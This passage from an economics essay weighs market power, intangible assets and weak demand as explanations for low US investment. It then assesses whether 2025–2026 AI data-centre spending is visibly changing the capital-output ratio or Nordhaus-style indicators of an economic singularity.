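|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of a dollar of capital | 18.9% | 13.3% |
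| Capital costs, share of output | 32% | 25% |
| Pure profits, share of output | −5.6% | 7.9% |

The increase in pure profits was worth $1.2 trillion in 2014, or about $14,600 for each employee.

Dividing capital costs by R gives the current-cost ratio, which rose from about 1.7 to 1.9. Cheap finance therefore brought in more capital, but the ratio would have risen to 2.4 if α and the markup had stayed constant.

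That shortfall alone doesn't prove that companies gained market power. If capital is a poor substitute for labour, with an elasticity of 0.5, the fall in R would have raised the ratio to only about 2.0. But cheaper capital should then have increased labour's share of income, whereas Barkai finds that labour's share fell by 11%. The joint fall in the shares of labour and capital is his best evidence for higher pure profits.

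Gutiérrez and Philippon find that companies invest less in more concentrated industries, even after allowing for Q and intangibles. Companies with more of their shares held by passive institutions, such as index funds, also invest less and return more cash to shareholders. Since 2005, listed companies have spent up to 3% of their assets a year on buying back their own shares. Concentration stayed stable in European industries that use very similar technology to American ones, so technology alone probably doesn't explain the American increase.

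These correlations don't establish cause, a question Gutiérrez and Philippon leave to companion papers that use natural experiments. Gutiérrez and Philippon also show why growth accounting may miss the effects of market power. When they simulated an economy with rising markups, the capital-output ratio fell, but in a standard decomposition the lost output showed up as slower productivity growth and a smaller supply of labour. Fernald and colleagues' finding that capital played no independent part in the productivity slowdown is therefore weak evidence against market power.

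### Objections to the markup estimates

Barkai's result depends on the return that shareholders require, which nobody observes. He assumes this return stays five percentage points above the yield on 10-year government bonds. If investors have become more worried about risk, the cost of capital has fallen less than he estimates, and pure profits have risen less.

Farhi and Gourio (2018), in *Accounting for Macro-Finance Trends*, infer the required return from share prices instead. In their model, it is roughly the dividend yield plus expected growth, which comes to about 5.8% for 1984–2000 (2.4% + 3.4%) and 4.9% for 2001–2016 (2.1% + 2.8%). The required return fell by only about one percentage point, while the real return on safe one-year government debt fell by about three, from 2.8% to −0.3%.

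Allowing for risk more than halves Farhi and Gourio's estimate of the increase in market power. Markups rise by 6.7 percentage points, from 7.9% to 14.6%, compared with 16.6 points when they leave risk out of the model. Leaving it out also requires technology to have shifted sharply towards labour, which they find hard to believe. Barkai cites several studies in which the extra return on shares has been constant or falling since the 1980s. If those studies are right, his estimate of the increase in pure profits is too low, so the dispute over risk is still open.

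Farhi and Gourio also calculate how much each cause contributed to the change in the current-cost ratio, which rose from 2.13 to 2.28 between the two periods:

| Cause | Effect on the ratio |
|---|---|
| Greater willingness to save | +0.29 |
| Slower fall in the price of capital goods | +0.18 |
| Slower productivity growth | +0.04 |
| Higher markups | −0.13 |
| Greater risk | −0.12 |
| Faster depreciation | −0.11 |

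Markups and risk each held down the current-cost ratio of capital to output by about the same amount, but the ratio still rose. The estimated effect of risk depends on how willing people are to shift spending between years. In the model, more risk discourages investment only if they are fairly willing to do so. Otherwise, they save more as a precaution, and the ratio rises.

Another objection is that part of what looks like pure profit may be the return on software, brands and know-how that the company paid for. Bontadini and colleagues argue that leaving these assets out biases estimates of markups, and adding them to Farhi and Gourio's model reduces the role of market power. Barkai tried many scenarios in which missing capital explained some of the increase in pure profits, but none explained all of it. Those that came closest required an implausibly large missing stock, much larger than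 all the structures, equipment and intellectual property in the official accounts.

The starting date of Barkai's trend also matters, because in 1984 interest rates were unusually high and corporations were earning less than their cost of capital. Farhi and Gourio study a longer period and find that the share of pure profits rose in the 1960s, fell in the 1970s and has risen since 1980. Some of the later increase may therefore be a recovery from a low point. They also cite Karabarbounis and Neiman's warning that estimated profits move so closely with interest rates that economists may be mismeasuring the cost of capital.

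### Weak demand, risk and finance

After the 2008 financial crisis, companies had less reason to expand because customers were buying less. Investment recovered slowly even though interest rates were near zero. Some economists saw this as secular stagnation, a lasting shortage of demand in which people want to save more than companies want to invest.

A slump raises the capital-output ratio at first, but low investment then reduces it. Suppose an economy growing 2% a year, with 5% depreciation, cuts investment from 24% of output to 20% for five years. Its ratio drops from 3.43 to 3.26. If investment then returns to 24%, about half of the loss remains ten years later. A temporary shortage of demand can therefore lower the ratio for a long time.

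The timing fits poorly, however, since the investment gap opened several years before the crisis. Profits don't fit well either, because from 2011 the operating return on business capital was close to its highest recorded level. Crouzet and Eberly add that companies as a group were lending to the rest of the economy, and that some industries with fast-growing sales invested little. Oil and gas producers invested heavily when hydraulic fracturing gave them new opportunities. A general shortage of demand or credit would not produce this pattern.

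Gutiérrez and Philippon also reject weak demand and greater risk as explanations because both should have lowered Q, which was high. This argument is less convincing, because the retailer with $50 million of missing assets would have a high Q even if nobody wanted another shop. Share prices can also be high despite greater risk if something else pushed them up. In Farhi and Gourio's model, extra saving alone would have raised share prices by about 31 years' worth of dividends, and greater risk lowered them by 13. A high Q shows that something besides risk and weak demand affected Q, but both could still have reduced investment.

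Gutiérrez and Philippon found little support for financial constraints as an explanation. The estimated effects of companies' need for outside finance, their dependence on banks and a shortage of safe assets were inconsistent or statistically insignificant. Their company data leave out small businesses, which rely most on bank loans, so a credit squeeze could have hurt those businesses without appearing in the results.

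### How much each explanation accounts for

Estimates of how much each cause contributes to the investment gap vary widely, even between versions of the same research. NBER's *Explaining Low Investment Spending* summarises an early draft by Gutiérrez and Philippon that attributed 80% of the decline to weaker competition and institutional share ownership. Their short later paper, *Ownership, Concentration, and Investment* (2018), lowers the figure to two thirds.

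| Estimate | Intangibles | Competition and share ownership |
|---|---|---|
| NBER summary of the early draft | No figure | 80% |
| Gutiérrez and Philippon, 2017 | A quarter to a third | The rest |
| Gutiérrez and Philippon, 2018 | A third | A half and a sixth |
| Crouzet and Eberly, company data | A quarter | No figure |
| Crouzet and Eberly, industry data | Up to three quarters | No figure |

Crouzet and Eberly (2021) put the contribution of intangibles at 30% to 60%. A third is a reasonable central guess, since it falls within or near most of these ranges.

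The contributions of intangibles and market power can't be added together because they overlap. If intangibles explained three quarters of the gap and market power half, the total would exceed 100%. Both grew in the same industries, and a patent or a famous brand is an intangible asset and a source of market power. A statistical model that includes both has to divide the shared part between them, and small changes in how researchers measure intangibles shift that division.

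### What the explanations imply for Nordhaus's test

The missing US capital stock grew too slowly in 2011–2019 to weaken Nordhaus's negative result. It grew 4.1% a year, even before subtracting output growth, compared with 9% in the early years of his simulation. Much of it, such as the value of brands, also has little to do with his model because it doesn't help machines do workers' jobs.

Counting missing intangibles doesn't reverse the result of his productivity test either. In official data, US productivity growth slowed from 1.11% a year before 1997 to 0.62% afterwards. Crouzet and Eberly's correction for intangibles and markups raises the later figure to 0.95%, which removes two thirds of the slowdown but doesn't show an acceleration.

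Market power can lower the capital-output ratio even when machines haven't changed, so the ratio is a poor guide to technology. But market power could hardly hide a singularity. By the formula above, markups would have to grow about 9% a year to cancel a 9% yearly rise in the ratio, so prices would double relative to costs every eight years.

The market power explanation does more to weaken a test that favoured a singularity, the rise in capital's share of income. Farhi and Gourio attribute the entire increase to markups and find that α, the contribution of capital to production, stayed at 0.24. Barkai finds that the share of income that pays for the use of capital fell. If either is right, capital's share has risen because owners collect more profit, and the trend is not evidence that machines are replacing workers.

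A fall in the capital-output ratio caused by weak demand would be temporary, so a test that ended during a weak recovery would provide little evidence about technology. Decades of weak investment demand would be evidence against a singularity, because the return on capital soars in Nordhaus's simulation, which should give companies a strong reason to invest. Farhi and Gourio find that the return on US capital before depreciation rose only from 14.0% in 1984–2000 to 14.9% in 2001–2016, and that it would have fallen without higher markups.

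## Whether AI investment is changing the ratio

US companies are spending a larger share of GDP on data centres and the equipment inside them than they spent on the telecoms boom of the late 1990s. As a result, the stock of computers is growing several times as fast as output. But the current-cost ratio of total capital to output has barely moved, because computers are only about 1% of private fixed assets and lose value quickly, and because other kinds of investment have weakened.

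### How much companies are investing

The dollar figures in this table come from a Federal Reserve note, *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (2026). The first three columns cover investment in the United States by all businesses. The last covers worldwide capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and, from 2024, the data-centre company CoreWeave.

| | Computers, $ billion | Data-centre construction, $ billion | Both, % of GDP | Six companies' capital spending, $ billion |
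|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 149 | 20 | 0.6% | 154 |
| 2024 | 179 | 35 | 0.7% | 248 |
| 2025 | 271 | 50 | 1.0% | 422 |
| First quarter of 2026, yearly rate | 384 | 57 | 1.4% | 624 |

Neither set of figures isolates AI. The official figures include ordinary office computers, which is why they already stood at $149 billion in 2023. The company figures include foreign data centres and much other spending. In the third quarter of 2026, for example, only $51 billion of the $79 billion Amazon spent went to its cloud business (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*).

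Spending has kept rising since the first quarter. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the Harvard economist Jason Furman (2026) puts it at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. His total is higher partly because it includes communications equipment. He also estimates how far spending exceeds its 2015–2022 trend, which better measures the boom. That excess reached 1.3% of GDP in the third quarter of 2026 and was on track to reach 1.6% by the end of the year.

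Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on capital in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, and Fitzgerald puts their planned spending for the whole year at $720–740 billion. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that adding SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's AI company xAI, brings the upper figure to $828 billion. Of the five companies, only Microsoft took in more cash from its operations that quarter than it spent on capital.

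The boom therefore depends increasingly on lenders and outside investors. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, projects that US AI investment will average 3.6% of GDP a year over 2025–2032, a larger share than the railway boom took. The projection assumes that developers complete 183 gigawatts of data centres by 2032, at about $41 billion per gigawatt.

### Furman's estimate of the effect on output

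Furman estimates that the AI investment boom has raised US GDP by only about 0.3%. In *What If?*, he explains that he first made FRB/US, the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy, reproduce what actually happened. He then removed the above-trend spending and solved the model again. The difference between the two paths is his estimate of the boom's effect.

Imports are the main reason the effect on GDP is so much smaller than the spending. GDP counts only what a country produces. If a company imports a $30,000 chip, statisticians add $30,000 to investment and subtract $30,000 for imports, so GDP doesn't change. Furman assumes imports supply close to 90% of the extra computers, 80% of the communications equipment and 10% of the construction, or about 75% overall. The extra spending equals 1.3% of GDP, and about 1 percentage point of that goes abroad. The remaining 0.3 points lead to further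 spending at home, but higher interest rates discourage some other investment.

*The AI Buildout and the Economy* reports that purchases of computers added an average of 0.47 percentage points to the yearly rate of GDP growth from the first quarter of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026. Changes in net exports of computers and parts subtracted 0.31 points, offsetting about two thirds of that gain.

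Furman had earlier calculated that without investment in data centres and information technology, the US economy would have grown at an annual rate of only 0.1% in the first half of 2025, as Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*. Furman's calculation removed this investment from GDP but still subtracted the imports that supplied much of it, so it greatly overstates how much growth depended on the boom.

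Furman warns that FRB/US, the model behind the newer estimate, tends to produce small responses. The simulation also leaves out any productivity gains from AI, although he thinks the signs of such gains are so far small and debatable. Adding the spending encouraged by rising share prices brings the total effect on GDP to about 0.6%.

An imported chip adds as much to the US capital stock as a domestic one, but buying it adds nothing to output that year. The AI boom should therefore raise the capital-output ratio slightly more than the same spending on American-made equipment would.

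### Why the total ratio barely moves

The steady-state formula shows how much capital the boom could eventually add. Suppose AI investment adds 2% of output every year, the new capital depreciates at 20% a year, and output grows 4.5% a year in money terms. Assuming that equipment prices don't rise with general inflation, the extra stock settles at

0.02 ÷ (0.20 + 0.045) = 0.08

The extra capital would equal 8% of a year's output, and half of it would be in place within three years. The current-cost ratio of all US fixed assets to GDP was 3.04 in the third quarter of 2025, so the extra capital would raise it to 3.12, or by less than 3%. The same ratio fell about twice as much between 2022 and 2024, mostly because of changes in prices. A boom of this size would therefore be almost impossible to see in the overall ratio.

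The result depends on how long AI chips last. The next table converts service lives into depreciation rates using the official rule for equipment, which divides 1.65 by the service life.

| Service life | Depreciation rate | Extra stock, % of a year's output | Total ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 55% | 3.4% | 3.07 |
| 6 years | 27.5% | 6.3% | 3.10 |
| About 8 years | 20% | 8.2% | 3.12 |
| 10 years | 16.5% | 9.5% | 3.14 |

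Alphabet told investors that its servers and networking equipment generally last six years, according to Fitzgerald. But a chip can keep working long after better ones have made it less valuable. Nvidia's H100 cost about $25 per trillion calculations a second when it came out in 2022, and the B200 cost about $15 in early 2025, a fall of 20% a year. By the same measure, the cost of Google's own chips fell 19% a year between 2021 and 2025. Owners of old chips compete with these new ones, so their chips should lose value at roughly that rate even before allowing for breakdowns or higher electricity use.

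Other evidence points to slower depreciation. Nvidia's B300, released in August 2025, cost $17 per trillion calculations a second. This was more than the B200, so the average fall in price since 2022 is only 12% a year. Shortages also keep old equipment valuable. Korean export prices for DRAM, the main type of computer memory, rose 28% in the year to May 2026. A depreciation rate of 20–30% seems a reasonable guess for now, and would put the extra stock at 6–8% of a year's output.

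The buildings last longer than the equipment. Alphabet spent 35% of its technical investment in the third quarter on data centres, which it expects to last between 7 and 40 years. If the same share of the hypothetical 2% went into structures lasting 20 years, and the rest into equipment lasting six, the extra stock would eventually reach about 12% of a year's output, two thirds of it in structures. But the structures would take almost eight years to reach half their final value.

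Van Nieuwerburgh's projection is a harder test because AI investment averages 3.6% of GDP for eight years. He estimates that IT equipment makes up about two thirds of the cost of an AI campus. Assuming the same service lives, the buildout would add capital worth about 14% of a year's output by 2032. This would raise the total ratio from 3.04 to about 3.18, an increase of less than 5%, even if none of the spending replaced other investment.

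Some AI investment is probably replacing other investment. By Furman's figures, private investment other than computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Over the past year, after adjusting for costs, factory construction fell 22%, and office and warehouse construction each fell 13%. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* that residential investment also fell, at an annual rate of 3.3% in the third quarter, and attributes the decline to competition from data centres.

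The drop in other investment is only about half as large as the AI boom, but the missing money would have gone into assets that last longer. If those assets depreciated at 5.7% a year, the average for private capital, a lasting cut of 0.7% of GDP would eventually remove capital worth 6.9% of a year's output. An AI boom of 1.3% of GDP, spent on assets that depreciate at 20% a year, would add only 5.3%. The AI capital builds up sooner, so the total ratio would be slightly higher than without either change for about a decade, and slightly lower after that. The drop in other investment may be partly due to high interest rates, and the drop may not last.

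The boom is also too small to reverse the decline in the real ratio of private capital to output, which fell about 0.9% a year between 2019 and 2024. Private capital is worth 2.4 years of output, so extra investment of 1.3% of GDP adds at most 0.5 percentage points a year to capital growth. The drop in other investment offsets about 0.3 points of that.

AI investment raises capital services more than it raises the capital stock, because capital services give short-lived assets more weight. If owners need a 5% return, using the hypothetical AI stock costs 25% of its value each year, or about 2% of output. If capital receives 40% of income, the AI stock would raise capital services by about 5%, almost twice the rise in the total stock.

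### Stanford's tracker

In June 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab launched the Takeoff Tracker, which it had renamed the Transformation Tracker by July. The lab uses it to follow 12 Nordhaus-style indicators and rates each as contradictory, neutral, mild or strong evidence of an AI-driven transformation.

The Lab rates each indicator by comparing recent data with simulations in which nothing new happened. It fits a straight-line trend to data from before 2020, usually starting in 1997, and measures how far and for how long the indicator tended to stray from it. It then simulates many possible paths after 2019, which fluctuate around the trend's 2010 level, as if the trend had stopped that year. If the latest one-year average is higher than 95% of the simulated values, the Lab rates the evidence as strong. Between 80% and 95% is mild, and 20% or below is contradictory.

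The Lab gave these ratings to the indicators closest to Nordhaus's tests on July 1, 2026:

| Indicator | Rating | Recent behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Output growth | Neutral | Near its historical average |
| Total factor productivity growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Labour productivity growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Capital share of income | Strong | Long upward trend continues |
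| Information-processing equipment, share of business equipment | Mild | Back to levels of the early 2000s |
| Software, share of software and research | Mild | Rising since the pandemic |
| Software and research, share of business capital | Strong | Long upward trend continues |

The two strong ratings don't show that AI has sped anything up, because both indicators were rising long before modern AI. The simulated trend stops in 2010, so an indicator can earn a strong rating just by continuing to rise as it did before. Suppose capital's share was 35% in 2010 and had been rising 0.3 percentage points a year. At that rate, it would be almost 40% by 2026. If it normally fluctuates by only a point or two, that would count as strong evidence, even though the trend hadn't changed. The Lab chose this design because it regards a persistent trend as evidence too.

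Even if nothing had changed and the trends were flat, each of the 12 indicators would have a one-in-five chance of a mild or strong rating, so two or three should get one by chance. Six had one in July, but several of them measure related things and could easily rise together.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), a research note last updated on August 10, uses data up to May and finds no evidence of transformation in seven indicators, mild evidence in three and strong evidence in two. The ratings have changed little since the launch, though the rating for real interest rates moved from neutral to mild between June and July.

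Later output figures look better but not extraordinary. GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) links the upward revision partly to spending on AI and software. But growth was only 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025 and 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026. The average over the four quarters was about 2.5% at most, so one strong quarter would do little to change a rating based on a one-year average.

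Productivity gives even less support for a take-off. Output per hour grew about 2.5% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, but total factor productivity grew only 0.07% after adjusting for how intensively firms used their workers and equipment, according to CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) concludes that AI's effect on productivity is small so far and that the recent pickup mostly has older causes. Productivity is growing faster in the industries most exposed to AI than elsewhere, but it grew about as fast in those industries in late 2023 and in 2008.

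### Which measures would move first

If AI began to replace workers across the economy, the stock of computers would probably be the first capital measure to move, because companies have to install chips before AI systems can do the work. That stock is already rising. If computers depreciate at 27.5% a year and the US stock was worth about $510 billion at the start of 2023, the investment figures above imply that it was worth $555 billion at the end of 2024 and $673 billion at the end of 2025. The stock therefore grew 21% in 2025, while nominal output grew only about 5%. At the early 2026 rate of investment, the stock would grow about 30% in 2026.

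The ratio of computers to output rose about 15% in 2025, faster than in the early years of Nordhaus's simulation, when effective capital rises 9% a year relative to output. But his 9% applies to all the capital in his model, and computers are only one part of US information capital. The computer stock is also the indicator most likely to give a false alarm, because companies buy chips when they expect AI to replace workers, whether or not it does. The telecoms boom of the late 1990s also produced a surge in equipment.

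Electricity capacity should rise soon afterwards, or earlier where builders have to secure power before ordering chips. The Stanford tracker, which measures electricity generation rather than capacity, rates recent growth in generation as mild evidence and growth in total energy consumption as neutral. Spending on power construction, which includes oil and gas, rose 6% over the past year by Furman's figures, while most other construction fell. The response so far is modest. New power stations take years to build, and data centres can use spare capacity in the meantime, so the early signs may be in orders and construction rather than in electricity use.

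Information capital's share of all capital would change more slowly, because the existing stock of other assets is large. Information-processing equipment's share of business equipment has only returned to its early-2000s level, although computers do far more now. The Lab measures these shares at current cost, so falling computer prices hide growth in computing power. The recent shortage of memory chips could likewise raise the share by raising prices, without adding computing power. Carollo and colleagues find that software prices have also risen.

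A high return on capital would be more convincing evidence that AI was replacing workers, because returns would fall if companies had built too many data centres. The evidence so far is mixed. Real interest rates are high enough for the tracker's mild rating, but investors may just expect the Federal Reserve to keep rates high because consumer prices rose 3.8% in the year to October. Corporate profits rose by $384 billion in the second quarter and $206 billion in the third, at annual rates. Together these increases equal about 1.5% of the value of private capital outside housing, which is a large gain for half a year. But profits also rise when suppliers charge more for scarce chips, and two quarters are too few to establish a trend.

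Reported profits from AI equipment also depend on the service life that accountants assume. If a company spreads the cost of $100 of servers evenly over six years, it subtracts about $17 a year from its profits. If the servers last only three years, the true cost is about $33 a year, so the company is overstating its yearly profit by almost $17. A data centre could therefore report good returns for several years while losing money.

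The tracker also measures how much of the money spent on a product, across its whole supply chain, goes to owners of capital rather than workers. This share is useful for assessing models in which machines build more machines, because it would approach 100% if they could do so without human labour. For electronics, the share is flat or falling slightly, so the chip boom still depends on workers about as much as before.

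Broad automation would eventually also raise capital's share of income. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) includes an extreme scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, output grows 15% a year, and labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. Capital's share would then rise nearly 4 percentage points a year, about eight times as fast as in the trend that Nordhaus extrapolated. An increase that fast would be visible within a year or two, whether the total capital-output ratio rose or fell.
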